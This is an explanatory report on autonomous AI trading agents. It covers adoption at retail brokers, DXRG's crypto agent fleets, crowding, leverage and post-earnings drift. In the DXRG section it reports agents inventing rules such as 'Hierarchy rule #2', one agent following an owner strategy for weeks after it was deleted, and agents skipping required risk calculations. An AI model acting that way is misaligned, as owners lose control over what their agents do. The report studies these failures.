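# Safety of Autonomous AI Agents That Trade on Public Information

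## What are AI trading agents, and what counts as public information?

An AI trading agent is software that uses an AI model to decide on trades and places the orders without a person approving each one. Computers have placed orders in financial markets for decades, mostly by following rules that people wrote in advance. In the newer agents, a general-purpose AI model takes in company filings and news as well as prices, all of which anyone can see, and decides whether to buy, sell or wait. During 2026 several retail brokers opened their systems to such agents, and some customers put money under the agents' control. An agent that misreads a filing can lose its owner's savings, and if thousands of agents misread it in the same way, they could move the price for everyone else.

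### One decision, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a company's shares close at $50. At 4:05 p.m. the company reports a quarterly profit of $1.20 a share, where analysts had expected $1.00 on average. The report triggers a language-model agent whose owner has told it to trade on earnings news. Such an agent's decisions come from a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

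The agent starts by collecting information. The model writes a short structured request, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The agent uses these requests to get the release, the latest share price, the analysts' forecasts and a list of what it already owns. It also retrieves notes on its earlier trades in the company from a database that serves as its memory.

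The model then reads the release and finds that part of the extra profit is a one-off tax gain and that the company has not raised its outlook for the year. It forecasts that a share is worth about $52. But the price has already jumped to $51.50 in evening trading, so only 50 cents of the expected rise is left.

Then the agent chooses an order, which is an instruction to a broker to buy or sell. A market order takes whatever price is available, while a limit order sets the worst acceptable price. The agent sends a limit order to buy 200 shares at no more than $51.60. The broker's software checks that the account holds enough money and passes the order to a trading venue. The agent then receives a report that it bought 100 shares at $51.50 and 100 at $51.60. If the forecast is right, the agent would make $90 before fees.

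The next day the shares close at $51.20, and the agent is down $70. It stores that result in its memory too, but the result is very weak evidence about the forecast because a share price can easily move by a dollar for unrelated reasons.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the same loop: the agent perceives the market, stores experience, reasons, executes, and learns from the outcome. Older machine-learning models in finance mostly produced only a forecast and left the trade to something else. Only 80 of the 185 studies tested a system that issued tradable decisions and was then affected by their outcomes in a simulation, a replay of past data or a live market. In many designs the model itself never changes, and the agent learns only through changes to its notes. The agent's written reasoning also may not match what produced the order, which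 is why Xia and colleagues want agents to keep structured logs of their decisions.

### Three kinds of automated trader

A *fixed-rule algorithm* follows a rule that a person wrote, such as "buy if profit beats the forecast by 10% and the price has risen less than 3%". Anyone who has the code can predict its behaviour. It is also fast. Professionals have long had tools that trade in milliseconds, according to a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

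A *reinforcement-learning trader* learns its trading rule by trial and error instead of having a person write it. The program makes trades in a simulated or historical market, receives a score for each (usually the profit minus costs), and shifts toward the actions that scored well. After many thousands of rounds, it has a rule stored as numbers in a table or a neural network. Training is slow, but the finished rule can run about as quickly as a hand-written one. The rule depends on the market the program practised in and the score its designers chose.

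A language-model agent has no trading rule in either sense. Its decision depends on a model that an AI company trained on a huge range of text, the owner's instructions, and the documents the agent has just read. Changing one sentence in the instructions can change the trade. These agents typically take seconds or minutes to decide, because the model produces its reasoning piece by piece, so they can't react to the headline profit figure before a program that trades in milliseconds. Any advantage would have to come from parts of the text that fast programs handle badly, or from prices that take hours or days to adjust.

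Evidence about one kind of agent does not easily apply to another. If two reinforcement-learning traders keep prices high, they learned to do so from the profits their past actions earned. Two language-model agents might do the same because of something in their training text or instructions, so the remedies would probably differ.

Real systems often mix the kinds. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a commentary from spring 2026, a hydrologist who had never traded describes building a system for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. An AI coding tool wrote the software. A language model reads news feeds, Reddit and Twitter and estimates how likely each event is. A fixed formula, the Kelly criterion, then sets the size of the bet. For a contract that costs $p$ and pays $1 if the event happens, with an estimated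 probability $q$, the formula stakes this share of the available money:

$$f = \frac{q - p}{1 - p}$$

At a price of 40 cents and an estimate of 50%, the stake is about 17% of the money. At an estimate of 45%, it is about 8%. Although the sizing code is entirely predictable, a five-point drop in the model's estimate halves the bet in this example.

### Orders, liquidity and borrowed money

In the example, the agent bought its second hundred shares at a higher price than its first. Suppose sellers were offering 100 shares at $51.50, 100 at $51.60 and 300 at $51.80. A buyer who wants all 500 pays $51.70 on average, 20 cents above the best price. This difference is called *price impact*, which is how far an order moves the price against the person who places it. Here it is about 39 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of one percent). *Liquidity* is how much a trader can buy or sell without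 moving the price far. If someone had been offering 10,000 shares at $51.50, the same order would have had no immediate price impact.

Price impact limits the profit from a correct forecast. If the shares really are worth $52, buying the first 200 earns $90, but buying the next 300 earns only $60, and buying more may not be worthwhile. A test that assumes every share trades at $51.50 would show a profit of $250 on the 500 shares instead of $150. Of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, only 47 included explicit trading costs.

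*Leverage* means trading with borrowed money. An investor with $10,000 who borrows another $10,000 can hold $20,000 of shares. A 10% fall leaves $18,000 of shares against a $10,000 loan, so the investor has lost 20% of their own money. Lenders protect themselves by requiring the investor's own stake to stay above a set fraction of the shares' value. If that fraction is 30%, the investor reaches the limit when the shares are worth about $14,300, a fall of about 29%. The broker can then sell the shares without the investor's consent, which is called a *forced liquidation*. The sale itself lowers the price further, at a time when buyers may be scarce.

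Retail customers can get far more leverage than this. TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) describes plans by Robinhood, a US brokerage, to offer Bitcoin and Ether contracts with up to ten times leverage. At ten times, a 10% fall in price wipes out the customer's stake, though the position would normally be liquidated before then.

### Public, private and inside information

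In this report, *public information* means anything an ordinary investor can lawfully see, such as news, company filings and past prices. It includes paid material that any customer can subscribe to. For example, Robinhood's marketplace for agents sells research and data from 11 outside firms for $5 to $30 a month, according to TradingPedia.

*Private information* is anything that some people know but the wider market does not. Trading on much of it is legal. For example, a fund may pay someone to count the lorries leaving a factory and trade on the count without publishing it. Trading on public information nearly always means trading on a private conclusion drawn from it, such as the agent's $52 forecast, which is private even though all its inputs were public.

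*Inside information* is nonpublic information that would move a price and that its holders may not lawfully trade on. The details vary by country. US law mostly depends on whether the trader breached a duty of trust, as when an employee buys shares before the company publishes its results, or a friend knowingly trades on that employee's tip. EU law is broader, covering people who have such information and know, or ought to know, that it is inside information.

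Timing alone can determine whether information is public. The invented company's results were inside information at 4:04 and public a minute later. The agent's sources matter too. An agent that reads only published filings is unlikely to come across inside information, but one with access to its owner's work email might find a draft of the results that looks much like the published version.

Economists have long disputed whether public information is useful to traders. The efficient-market hypothesis, which Eugene Fama put into its standard form in 1970, holds that prices already reflect the information available. Its weak form covers only past prices, its semi-strong form covers all public information, and its strong form covers private information as well. If the semi-strong form were exactly true, the jump from $50 to $51.50 would already be the right response to the earnings release,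 and an agent that kept finding another 50 cents of value would on average be wrong. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that prices cannot perfectly reflect information that is costly to gather, because nobody could then earn back the cost of studying companies, and the studying that makes prices accurate would stop. Some reward for studying public information must therefore remain. It could come from underreaction, where a price at first moves only part of the way that the news justifies.

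### Use of agents by late 2026

Robinhood announced on 27 May 2026 that customers could connect an outside AI agent to a separate account that holds only the money they put there (Robinhood, 2026). Agents could trade only shares at first, and the company warned that they might place orders without the customer's input on each one. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to reach outside data and services.

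Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, according to a company figure that The Information compared with its total of 27.7 million customers. In its second-quarter results, as carried by Mondo Visione, Robinhood reported that nearly 100,000 customers had agentic accounts and that these held over $100 million. By late September the company's count was over 150,000. On 27 October its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that the accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese-language transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

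That is fast growth from a very small base. Robinhood reported nearly $400 billion in total customer assets on the same call, so agentic accounts held about 0.06% of the total. The average agentic account probably contained $1,700 or less.

Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, a figure that has been widely repeated. TradingPedia describes the same figure as tool queries, which would include simple price requests. TradingPedia's description is much more plausible, because 30 million a day is about 200 per account, an absurd number of trades for accounts of that size.

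The account totals are also a poor guide to how many agents trade unsupervised. At the end of September, Robinhood added agents to its app for all of its roughly 29 million customers, who choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English. According to Roberts, users can opt to approve each trade, but according to Robinhood's undated product page, *Put institutional power to work*, approvals are on by default. With approvals on, the product is an assistant that proposes trades, so it doesn't meet this report's definition of an AI trading agent.

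Other brokers have published less. Moomoo opened to agents in April 2026, and its US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimated in the September Hindustan Times report that agents could execute about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year. McDonald has a commercial interest in that forecast, and the measured share could be quite different. Webull, Public, eToro and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents. A 19-year-old Public customer described an agent that searches options data for large, aggressive trades, scores them, and copies the direction of those with the highest scores.

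Crypto markets allow trading without a broker. A crypto wallet is essentially a secret key, and software that holds the key can move the money. Polymarket, a prediction market whose users trade from such wallets, may be where automation has gone furthest. The CNA commentary reports that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts were bots, and cites an estimate by the analytics firm LayerHub that AI agents ran more than 30% of its wallets. Both numbers are second-hand and fairly uncertain. A bot may be a fixed-rule algorithm with no AI model in it, and because one person can open many wallets, the share of wallets run by agents may differ from the share of money they control.

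Professional investors were more reserved. In WTOP News' *AI Stock Trading* (2026), published in February, Matthew Lyberg, who leads AI for the asset manager Manulife, described AI as an accelerator, not an autonomous decision-maker. In *Agents are invading. Will it stick?*, Graham (2026) found that agentic features were becoming commonplace in the workflow tools of capital markets by September. A tool that helps with a trader's paperwork, however, has far less autonomy than one that decides what to buy. On 20 November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that professional traders expected to keep their jobs for a while yet, because of the risk of agents going rogue and the value of human relationships. Both reasons matter much less to someone trying out an agent with $1,700 than to a trader who has to sell a very large holding of bonds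 for a client, often by contacting dealers one at a time, and answer for the result.

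## How do language-model agents behave when they trade?

The fullest record of how language-model agents trade comes from DX Research Group (DXRG), a laboratory that builds trading agents for cryptocurrency markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents that the group ran between February and August 2026. Most accounts in each fleet lost money.

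### The two fleets

The first fleet ran for 21 days from 26 February. Users put real ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, into 3,505 accounts, each with its own agent. The agents could trade 12 memecoins, which are crypto tokens with no business or earnings behind them. About every five minutes, each agent's model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, read market data and the owner's instructions, then chose to buy, sell or do nothing. Owners could change the instructions or pause the agent, but they couldn't pick trades themselves. Every trade cost 2.3% in fees. The median account ended with about 49% of its money, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Together, users still withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so the losses must have been very uneven.

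The second fleet began in June and was still running in mid-August. Users created between 500 and 599 agents, of which about 100 were active at any one time, nearly all on a later Qwen model. The agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow an asset's price, never expire, and allow leverage. Most accounts were paper accounts, which started with a pretend $10,000 and traded at live prices.

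Real losses would probably have been larger than those in the paper accounts, which filled every order at the current price with no slippage (the gap between the price a trader sees and the price they get). The accounts also paid no funding, the regular payments between holders that keep a perpetual future close to the asset's price, and they liquidated losing positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would. Only six of 19 users traded real money, and these low numbers suggest that a handful of people made most of the hundreds of agents.

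Both fleets traded only crypto, where there are few company filings to read, so the results may not carry over to agents that trade shares on earnings news. The authors also built both systems, and their main conclusion is that the software around the model, which is what they make, matters more than the model. DXRG had promoted the first fleet by saying that everyone would have the same model and strategy would be "the only edge". But the authors report heavy losses and withdraw three of their earlier results, which makes the rest more credible.

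### Settings and instructions

Owners in both fleets had five sliders, each running from 1 to 5, for trading frequency, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. They could also write a strategy in plain language. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, April 2026) found that the sliders worked in the first fleet. Agents on the lowest frequency setting traded on 2.8% of their turns, and agents on the highest traded on 16.8%. The trade-size slider moved the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ether to about 95%. In the second fleet, each step on the risk slider added about 0.4 to an agent's leverage.

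The September paper's own evidence only partly supports its conclusion that settings like these shape behaviour more than anything in the strategy text. In the first fleet, text that pushed for more trading raised the trading rate at the lowest activity setting from about 1.5% of turns to 4%, still far below the rate at the highest setting. But in the second fleet, strategy text routinely overrode the slider for trading frequency. When owners named a leverage in the text, agents followed it closely (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match). It seems that agents follow precise instructions wherever they find them, and that the designers' software determines which instruction takes priority when two conflict.

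In the first fleet, owners who specified things like exit conditions made a profit 4.2 times as often as owners who gave vague instructions, such as to outperform or pick winners. Owners chose how to instruct their agents, though, and those who write precise instructions may know more about trading.

Stronger evidence comes from tests before the launch, in which the group replayed the same market situations with different prompts. Moving one sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first raised the share of agents' reasoning that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%, and led some agents to stop trading. In another version, the designers gave each activity level a rough minimum share of turns on which to wait. The model treated these minimums as targets, and agents on the highest activity setting traded less often than agents on the middle one. In one test population,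 57% of decisions to sell cited a rule that the agents had invented, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". Removing law-like wording from the prompt and telling the model that its past decisions were not precedents cut this to 3%.

An agent can also keep following an instruction after its owner has deleted it. One agent in the second fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy and was still citing it three weeks later.

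### Following instructions at a loss

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, studied how closely agents stick to their instructions in a setting where the right price is known. Eight agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded one share in a simulated market. The share paid an expected dividend of $1.40 a round and cash earned 5% interest, so the share's value was

$$V = \frac{1.40}{0.05} = 28 \text{ dollars.}$$

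The agents differed mainly in a short role description. The prompt for a value investor, for example, was to buy undervalued assets and sell overvalued ones, while a momentum trader's prompt included the phrase "the trend is your friend". Lopez-Lira varied the price from a tenth of the share's value to 3.5 times its value and recorded what each type did. Value investors mostly bought below $28 and sold above it. Momentum traders' decisions depended less on value and more on the recent trend.

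In these simulations, agents kept to the roles described in their prompts even when doing so lost money. They pursued profit only to the extent that they were instructed to. In slides from November 2025, Lopez-Lira wrote that language models "do not care about money, unless instructed to do so". An owner may therefore be wrong to assume that a trading agent is trying to make a profit.

This can leave a price wrong for a long time. When the simulated share started at $14, trading moved it up towards its true value of $28. When it started at $56, it stayed far too high for all 15 rounds. The choice of agents may explain part of the difference. Two of the eight had instructions to believe that the higher of two possible dividends was 80–90% likely, when the true chance was 50%. That belief implies a value of $40 to $44. No pessimists balanced them, and agents could not bet on a fall by selling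 borrowed shares. The outcome may also vary a lot between runs, since the paper's sample prompt shows a market that opened at $56 and traded at $28 one round later.

### What agents choose to buy

On each turn, agents in DXRG's second fleet saw a list of "movers": the three assets that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three with the most trading. Agents could trade about 100 assets, but 46.5% of the positions they opened were in assets on this list, compared with the 8.9% expected if they had chosen at random.

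Large movers might attract a trader even if they weren't listed, so Barton and colleagues compared assets just above and below the list's cutoff. The third-biggest and fourth-biggest gainers are usually very similar, but only the third appeared on the screen. Agents opened 290 positions in third-ranked gainers and 160 in fourth-ranked ones. After adjusting for the general effect of a higher rank, Barton and colleagues estimate that appearing on the list made an asset 1.75 times as likely to be chosen (uncertainty range 1.49 to 2.06). This comparison is the study's best evidence of cause and effect, and it means that whoever designs an agent's screen strongly influences what the agent buys, perhaps unintentionally.

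The agents also chased recent rises. The assets they picked had risen about 1.4% on average in the previous four hours. Over the next four hours, the average change was −0.07%, which is not clearly different from zero. Language models do this even without a list of gainers. According to notes on a talk by Clifton Green, published by Princeton (2026), they rely heavily on past returns when ranking stocks by expected return, and careful prompting reduces this only modestly.

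When language models pick ordinary shares, they favour large, expensive companies that are often in the news. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several models every day to pick stocks for a hypothetical household. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, the chosen companies had an average of 156,800 news articles each, against 16,500 for the average company. Their average book-to-market ratio, which divides a company's accounting value by its stock-market value, was 0.24 against 0.71, meaning their shares were more expensive relative to accounting value. ChatGPT 5.0 put 18–20% of the money into the chipmaker Nvidia.

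Large companies get more news coverage, so it is hard to separate a preference for well-known companies from a preference for large ones. Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention is the main driver. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) reports that most models tested preferred larger companies, and suggests this is because training data contains more text about them. *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a company's size and valuation both raised the confidence of Qwen models, the family that DXRG used.

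A preference for expensive companies isn't necessarily a mistake, since some are expensive because they are growing fast. In the household study, the models' portfolios beat the S&P 500 index of large US companies by about 1.7% over six months. They beat stocks of similar size, price and momentum by only about 0.6%, which could easily be luck. The models seem to have gained mostly from holding a type of stock that was doing well, and they took on a lot of risk by holding so few companies.

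### Crowding

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in the first fleet bought the same memecoin, FEET, within one hour. Purchases peaked at 441 in a minute. The agents could not message each other, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and recent gains that the next agent saw. They also shared a model and a prompt template, and could choose from only 12 tokens. Barton and colleagues do not claim to know how much each of these factors contributed.

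Selling came in bursts too. The authors counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. The largest burst had 438 sales, with a median of 9.5 seconds between one agent's sale and the next.

Portfolios also became more alike over the 21 days. The overlap between two accounts is the number of tokens that both held divided by the number that at least one held. Two accounts with four tokens each, two of them in common, would score 2/6, or 0.33. The average across pairs rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Some of that rise may come from the contest's rules, which removed the weakest token at intervals. With fewer tokens available, even accounts that choose at random will overlap more.

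However, about 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it. Agents that share a model can trade in opposite directions when their settings, holdings and instructions differ. A later section covers whether such agents could still destabilise a larger market.

### Leverage that ignores risk

Unlike a careful trader, the agents in the second fleet did not use less leverage on more volatile assets. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by volatility, which they measured as the standard deviation of the asset's hourly returns over the day before the agent opened the position.

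| Group | Hourly volatility (basis points) | Median leverage | Median position size | Share liquidated | Median return (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 30.8 | 5× | $3,500 | 0.7% | −10.6 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 5× | $4,000 | 2.2% | −34.3 |
| 3 | 70.3 | 5× | $5,000 | 4.6% | −44.5 |
| 4 | 93.9 | 5× | $5,140 | 3.9% | −49.0 |
| 5 | 121.8 | 5× | $5,405 | 3.6% | −54.9 |
| 6 (wildest) | 175.2 | 5× | $5,000 | 4.3% | −98.2 |

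Median leverage was five times in every volatility group, and positions were somewhat larger in the more volatile assets. At five times leverage, a price move of about 20% in the wrong direction wipes out the stake. If hourly moves are independent, daily volatility is hourly volatility multiplied by the square root of 24, or about 1.5% for the least volatile group and 8.6% for the most volatile. A 20% move would be about 13 standard deviations in the least volatile group, which is close to impossible on an ordinary day, but only 2.3 in the most volatile. To take the same risk in the most volatile group as in the least volatile, an agent would have had to cut its leverage from five times to about 0.9 times.

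Only 205 positions (3.2%) ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the total amount lost on losing trades. Of these, 128 (62%) came from agents with a momentum strategy and the trading-frequency slider at its maximum, although such agents produced only about 11% of all positions. That implies roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of the others. None of the 411 momentum positions with the slider set lower were liquidated.

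The paper interprets this as showing that owners chose the risk when they set up their agents. That is plausible, but owners who pick the fastest setting may also make other aggressive choices. Only 70 agents held positions under this configuration, so one or two people's habits could have had a large effect.

### Why stating the danger did not help

DXRG tried to fix this through the prompt. It told the model to calculate and state its liquidation distance before opening any trade. This is how far the price would have to move before the exchange closed the position. Agents did so in only 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and they chose the same position sizes either way. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of positions with a stated distance and 1.2% of those without one.

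Stating the distance did not necessarily cause the extra liquidations, because the agents chose when to state it. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state it when a trade was already aggressive. The more important result is that the sizes stayed the same. An agent's leverage came mostly from its slider or from a number in its strategy text. Nothing in the process made the order depend on the calculation, so the model could calculate the distance correctly and then use the leverage it was going to use anyway.

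The number may also have been the wrong one to ask for. Liquidation distance is approximately

$$d = \frac{1}{L} - m,$$

where $L$ is the leverage and $m$ is the small share of the position's value that the exchange requires the trader to keep. In the paper accounts $m$ was 0.4%, so at five times leverage the distance was about 19.6% for every asset, calm or wild. An agent that states "19.6%" has learned nothing about how likely the asset is to move that far. A prompt that asked for the distance in days of normal price movement might have worked better, although the model could have ignored that too. A hard limit on leverage would not rely on the model's cooperation, because the software could reject the order whatever the model had written.

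### Gains that agents did not keep

Of the 6,400 positions, 43.2% showed a gain of at least 3% at some point in the 24 hours after the agent opened them. Of these, 49.3% still closed at a loss, and only 13.3% kept at least half of their best gain. Barton and colleagues treat this as one of the fleet's main failings.

The figures are less damning than they look. Prices that move at random also reach temporary highs. If an asset has hourly volatility $\sigma$ and no tendency to rise or fall, the chance that it gains at least $a$ at some point within 24 hours is approximately

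$$P = 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{24}}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $a$ at 3% and the six volatilities in the table, the average chance is about 42%, almost exactly what the agents achieved. So the agents probably had no special ability to find winners that they then wasted. Many also held for only a couple of hours, so some of the gains may have come after they had already sold.

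If software had automatically closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, results would have improved by an estimated 39 basis points per position, with about 60% of the improvement coming from avoided liquidations. The agents' own decisions about when to sell were therefore worse than a very simple rule. But none of the 16 exit rules tested would have made the agents profitable overall, so poor exits were only part of the problem.

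### Comparison with people and between models

Agents in the second fleet made money less often than 1,961 human traders with accounts of $1,000 to $100,000 on the same exchange, Hyperliquid. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of completed trades and the people on 50%. Both groups typically held positions for about two hours. Over a week, 15% of the agents made a profit, compared with 53% of the human accounts.

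The nine-point gap in winning trades between the agents and the human traders could be due to chance. It is based on 353 trades by agents, which would give a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points if the trades were independent. But trades on the same day share the same market, and according to the paper, treating them as independent makes uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. The corrected standard error is about 6.5 points. The agents also bet on rising prices more often than the people did (78% of positions against 60%), so a few bad days for crypto would have hurt them more. The human traders came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may be better than average.

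The fleet's overall losses are harder to attribute to a bad week. It lost $217,000, mostly pretend money, between 8 June and 26 July, and would still have lost $148,000 without fees.

To test whether a better model would make better choices, the group replayed 416 situations from the fleet's records with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models. The models' average shortfalls from the best available choice ranged from 263.3 to 264.4 basis points, a spread far too small to distinguish from noise. Claude was more consistent. When the group repeated a situation and required a trade, Claude changed its choice in 35% of cases, compared with 90–95% for the Qwen models. Claude also cost about 25 times as much to run.

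By contrast, the University of Hong Kong (HKU) reported pronounced gaps between ten models that traded in a live market. The replay cannot rule out such gaps elsewhere. The replay's three models all performed at about chance level, scoring between 0.486 and 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. Short-term crypto prices may contain very little that any model could find. If so, a much better model would score about the same as a worse one. A company's earnings report contains more information that a capable reader can use.

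## Why do prices react slowly to public news, and can a language model profit from it?

For much of the twentieth century, share prices underreacted when companies released their results, moving part of the way at first and then drifting in the same direction for weeks. In theory, each price should have adjusted in a single jump, because every investor received the results at the same moment. Language-model agents usually miss the first jump, so any profit they make from public news would mostly have to come from the drift.

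### Post-earnings drift

Ball and Brown (1968), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Accounting Income Numbers*, compared US companies' annual profits with simple forecasts and tracked share prices before and after the results came out. Most of the price movement came before the results. Ball and Brown estimated that faster sources, perhaps including interim reports, had already conveyed 85 to 90% of what the annual report contained. But prices kept moving in the direction of the surprise for up to two months after the results. This troubled Ball and Brown, according to a textbook chapter on the study, also titled *Ball and Brown (1968)*.

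Bernard and Thomas (1989), in *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift*, compared two explanations for the drift, a reward for risk and a delayed reaction to news, and favoured the delayed reaction. According to the encyclopedia article *Post–earnings-announcement drift*, they found in a follow-up the next year that 25–30% of the drift came in the three-day periods around the company's later earnings announcements, which cover only about 5% of trading days. A reward for risk has no obvious reason to arrive on those days, but investors who hadn't worked out what one good quarter implies for the next would be surprised again then. Even Eugene Fama, the best-known defender of efficient markets, called the drift the "granddaddy of underreaction events" (quoted in a literature review by Fink, 2020).

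Profiting from slow price reactions was never easy. In *Liquidity and post earnings announcement drift*, Chordia, Goyal and colleagues simulated buying shares in companies with good earnings surprises and betting against those with bad ones. This earned 2.43% a month in the least liquid shares and 0.04% in the most liquid. Trading costs would have taken up 70–100% of the simulated profits.

Most of the drift has since disappeared. Martineau, in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, examined US earnings announcements up to 2019 and found that surprises relative to analysts' forecasts stopped predicting later returns in 2006 for all but the smallest companies, and in 2016 for the smallest. One likely reason is that market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, now revise their prices as soon as news arrives, without waiting for anyone to trade. Using a cruder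 measure of surprise, Martineau still found some drift among tiny companies, mostly those that no analyst follows, but it lasted five days at most. For an agent that trades on earnings, the evidence of drift is therefore weakest among large companies.

### Why prices stop short

The simplest cause is that investors have limited attention. Hundreds of companies may report earnings on the same evening, and few investors read more than a handful of the releases. DellaVigna and Pollet found in 2009 that when companies reported on a Friday, prices responded less at first and drifted more afterward.

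News can also be hard to interpret. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) gives the example of the headline "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback", about two US health insurers. A data vendor's software scored this as good news for Humana, but Humana's shareholders had probably just lost the premium a buyer would have paid them.

In Lopez-Lira and Tang's theoretical model, some traders understand all of the news at once and others understand only part of it. The price is an average of their valuations, with more weight on the more precise ones. Suppose news justifies a 4% rise, but the second group sees only a 2% rise. If the two groups have equal weight, the price first rises 3%, and the last 1% comes when the slower group catches up.

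Trading costs and risk can stop the better-informed traders before they have pushed the price to the right level. If buying and later selling costs 0.5%, nobody gains by closing a gap of 0.4%. Larger gaps survive because of risk. A share that typically moves 2% a day will move about 2.8% over two days for reasons unrelated to the news, so a trader hoping to gain 1% could easily lose money. Funds that trade with borrowed or clients' money can't take many such losses. Betting on a fall is harder still, because the trader has to borrow shares, sell them, and buy them back later, which means paying a fee and risking unlimited losses. The model therefore predicts more drift after bad news and in small companies' shares.

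### What is left when the order fills

Suppose a share costs $100 and good news justifies a 4% rise, to $104. By the time an agent has read the news and its order fills, the price is $103. If the price then reaches $104, the agent gains $1 on $103, or 0.97%. Buying and later selling costs a total of 0.2%, which leaves about 0.77%. That is $77 on a $10,000 position, or $13 on the full $1,700 in a typical Robinhood agentic account.

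Delay, order size and competition all reduce this. With the starting gap rounded to 1%, the return is approximately

$$r = g \cdot 2^{-t/h} - c - 2\sigma\sqrt{q}$$

where $g$ is the 1% gap, $t$ is any further delay, $h$ is the time in which half the remaining gap closes, and $c$ is the 0.2% cost. The last term is price impact, paid once when buying and once when selling. It follows a common rule of thumb, which Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, also applies to simulated trades. Under this rule, an order moves the price by the share's daily volatility $\sigma$ times the square root of $q$, the order's size as a fraction of a normal day's trading. The table assumes that half the gap closes every hour and that daily volatility is 2%.

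| Trade | Gap left | Round-trip cost | Price impact | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny order, no further delay | 1.00% | 0.20% | about 0 | 0.80% |
| Tiny order, one hour later | 0.50% | 0.20% | about 0 | 0.30% |
| Tiny order, two hours later | 0.25% | 0.20% | about 0 | 0.05% |
| 1% of a day's trading, no further delay | 1.00% | 0.20% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 4% of a day's trading, no further delay | 1.00% | 0.20% | 0.80% | 0 |

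If ten agents each buy 0.4% of a day's trading volume at the same moment, they move the price as much as one trader buying 4%. That price move wipes out the profit of about 0.55% that any one of them would have kept by trading alone.

Under these assumptions, a single agent's most profitable order is about 1.8% of a day's trading. For a small company with $5 million of shares traded a day, that means an $89,000 order and a profit of $237. A large fund has little reason to pay an analyst to look for $237, which helps explain why gaps in small companies' shares persist. The search might be worthwhile with a cheap AI agent. But Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* that model reasoning and tool use also cost money, and an agent may read dozens of releases for every trade it makes.

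The 4% in the example is also the agent's estimate, not a known figure. If the correct rise is either 4% or 2%, the agent has to be right 60% of the time to break even after the 0.2% cost.

### Headlines scored by language models

Lopez-Lira and Tang tested whether language models could find such gaps. They collected about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. Their main model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021, so the data should not have included what happened next. They asked GPT-4 whether each headline was good, bad or uncertain for the company's share price in the short term. They then simulated a portfolio that took new positions every day, buying shares in companies with good news and selling short those with bad news.

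About 82% of the headlines came out while the market was closed. For these, the study distinguishes between the first reaction (from the previous closing price to the next opening price) and the drift from that opening to the same day's close. The first reaction would have earned the portfolio 3.06% on average, with gains on 93.3% of days, but the simulated portfolio could not trade until the market opened. The drift added only 0.34% and was positive on 58% of days, so the portfolio missed about nine-tenths of the combined move. Returns on the second day added a further 0.19%, and nothing significant followed.

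The drift was concentrated where the theory predicted. It was more than five times as strong for small companies as for others. Bad news accounted for 26 of the 34 basis points, although the largest third of companies showed no drift after bad news.

Prices absorbed earnings reports and clinical trial results at once, but drifted by 22 to 34 basis points in the direction of GPT-4's score after dividend announcements, healthcare conference presentations and reports of share dealing by company insiders. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that markets are slow with information that takes complex reasoning. Dividends don't fit that explanation well, because they are simple to understand and the older GPT-3.5 scored them about as well as GPT-4 did. Complex headlines also produced no more reliable drift than simple ones. Neglect and trading costs may therefore explain more of the drift than complexity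 does.

Before costs, the strategy gained about 700% over the whole period. With a round-trip cost of 5 basis points, it gained a little over 300%, and with 10 basis points, a little over 100%. At 20 basis points, the cost in the worked example, it made no profit. Costs had such a large effect because the strategy traded about 190% of the portfolio's value each day, so each basis point of cost reduced the daily return by nearly two basis points. These costs represent commissions and price impact and do not appear to include the fee for borrowing shares, although most of the profit came from short selling.

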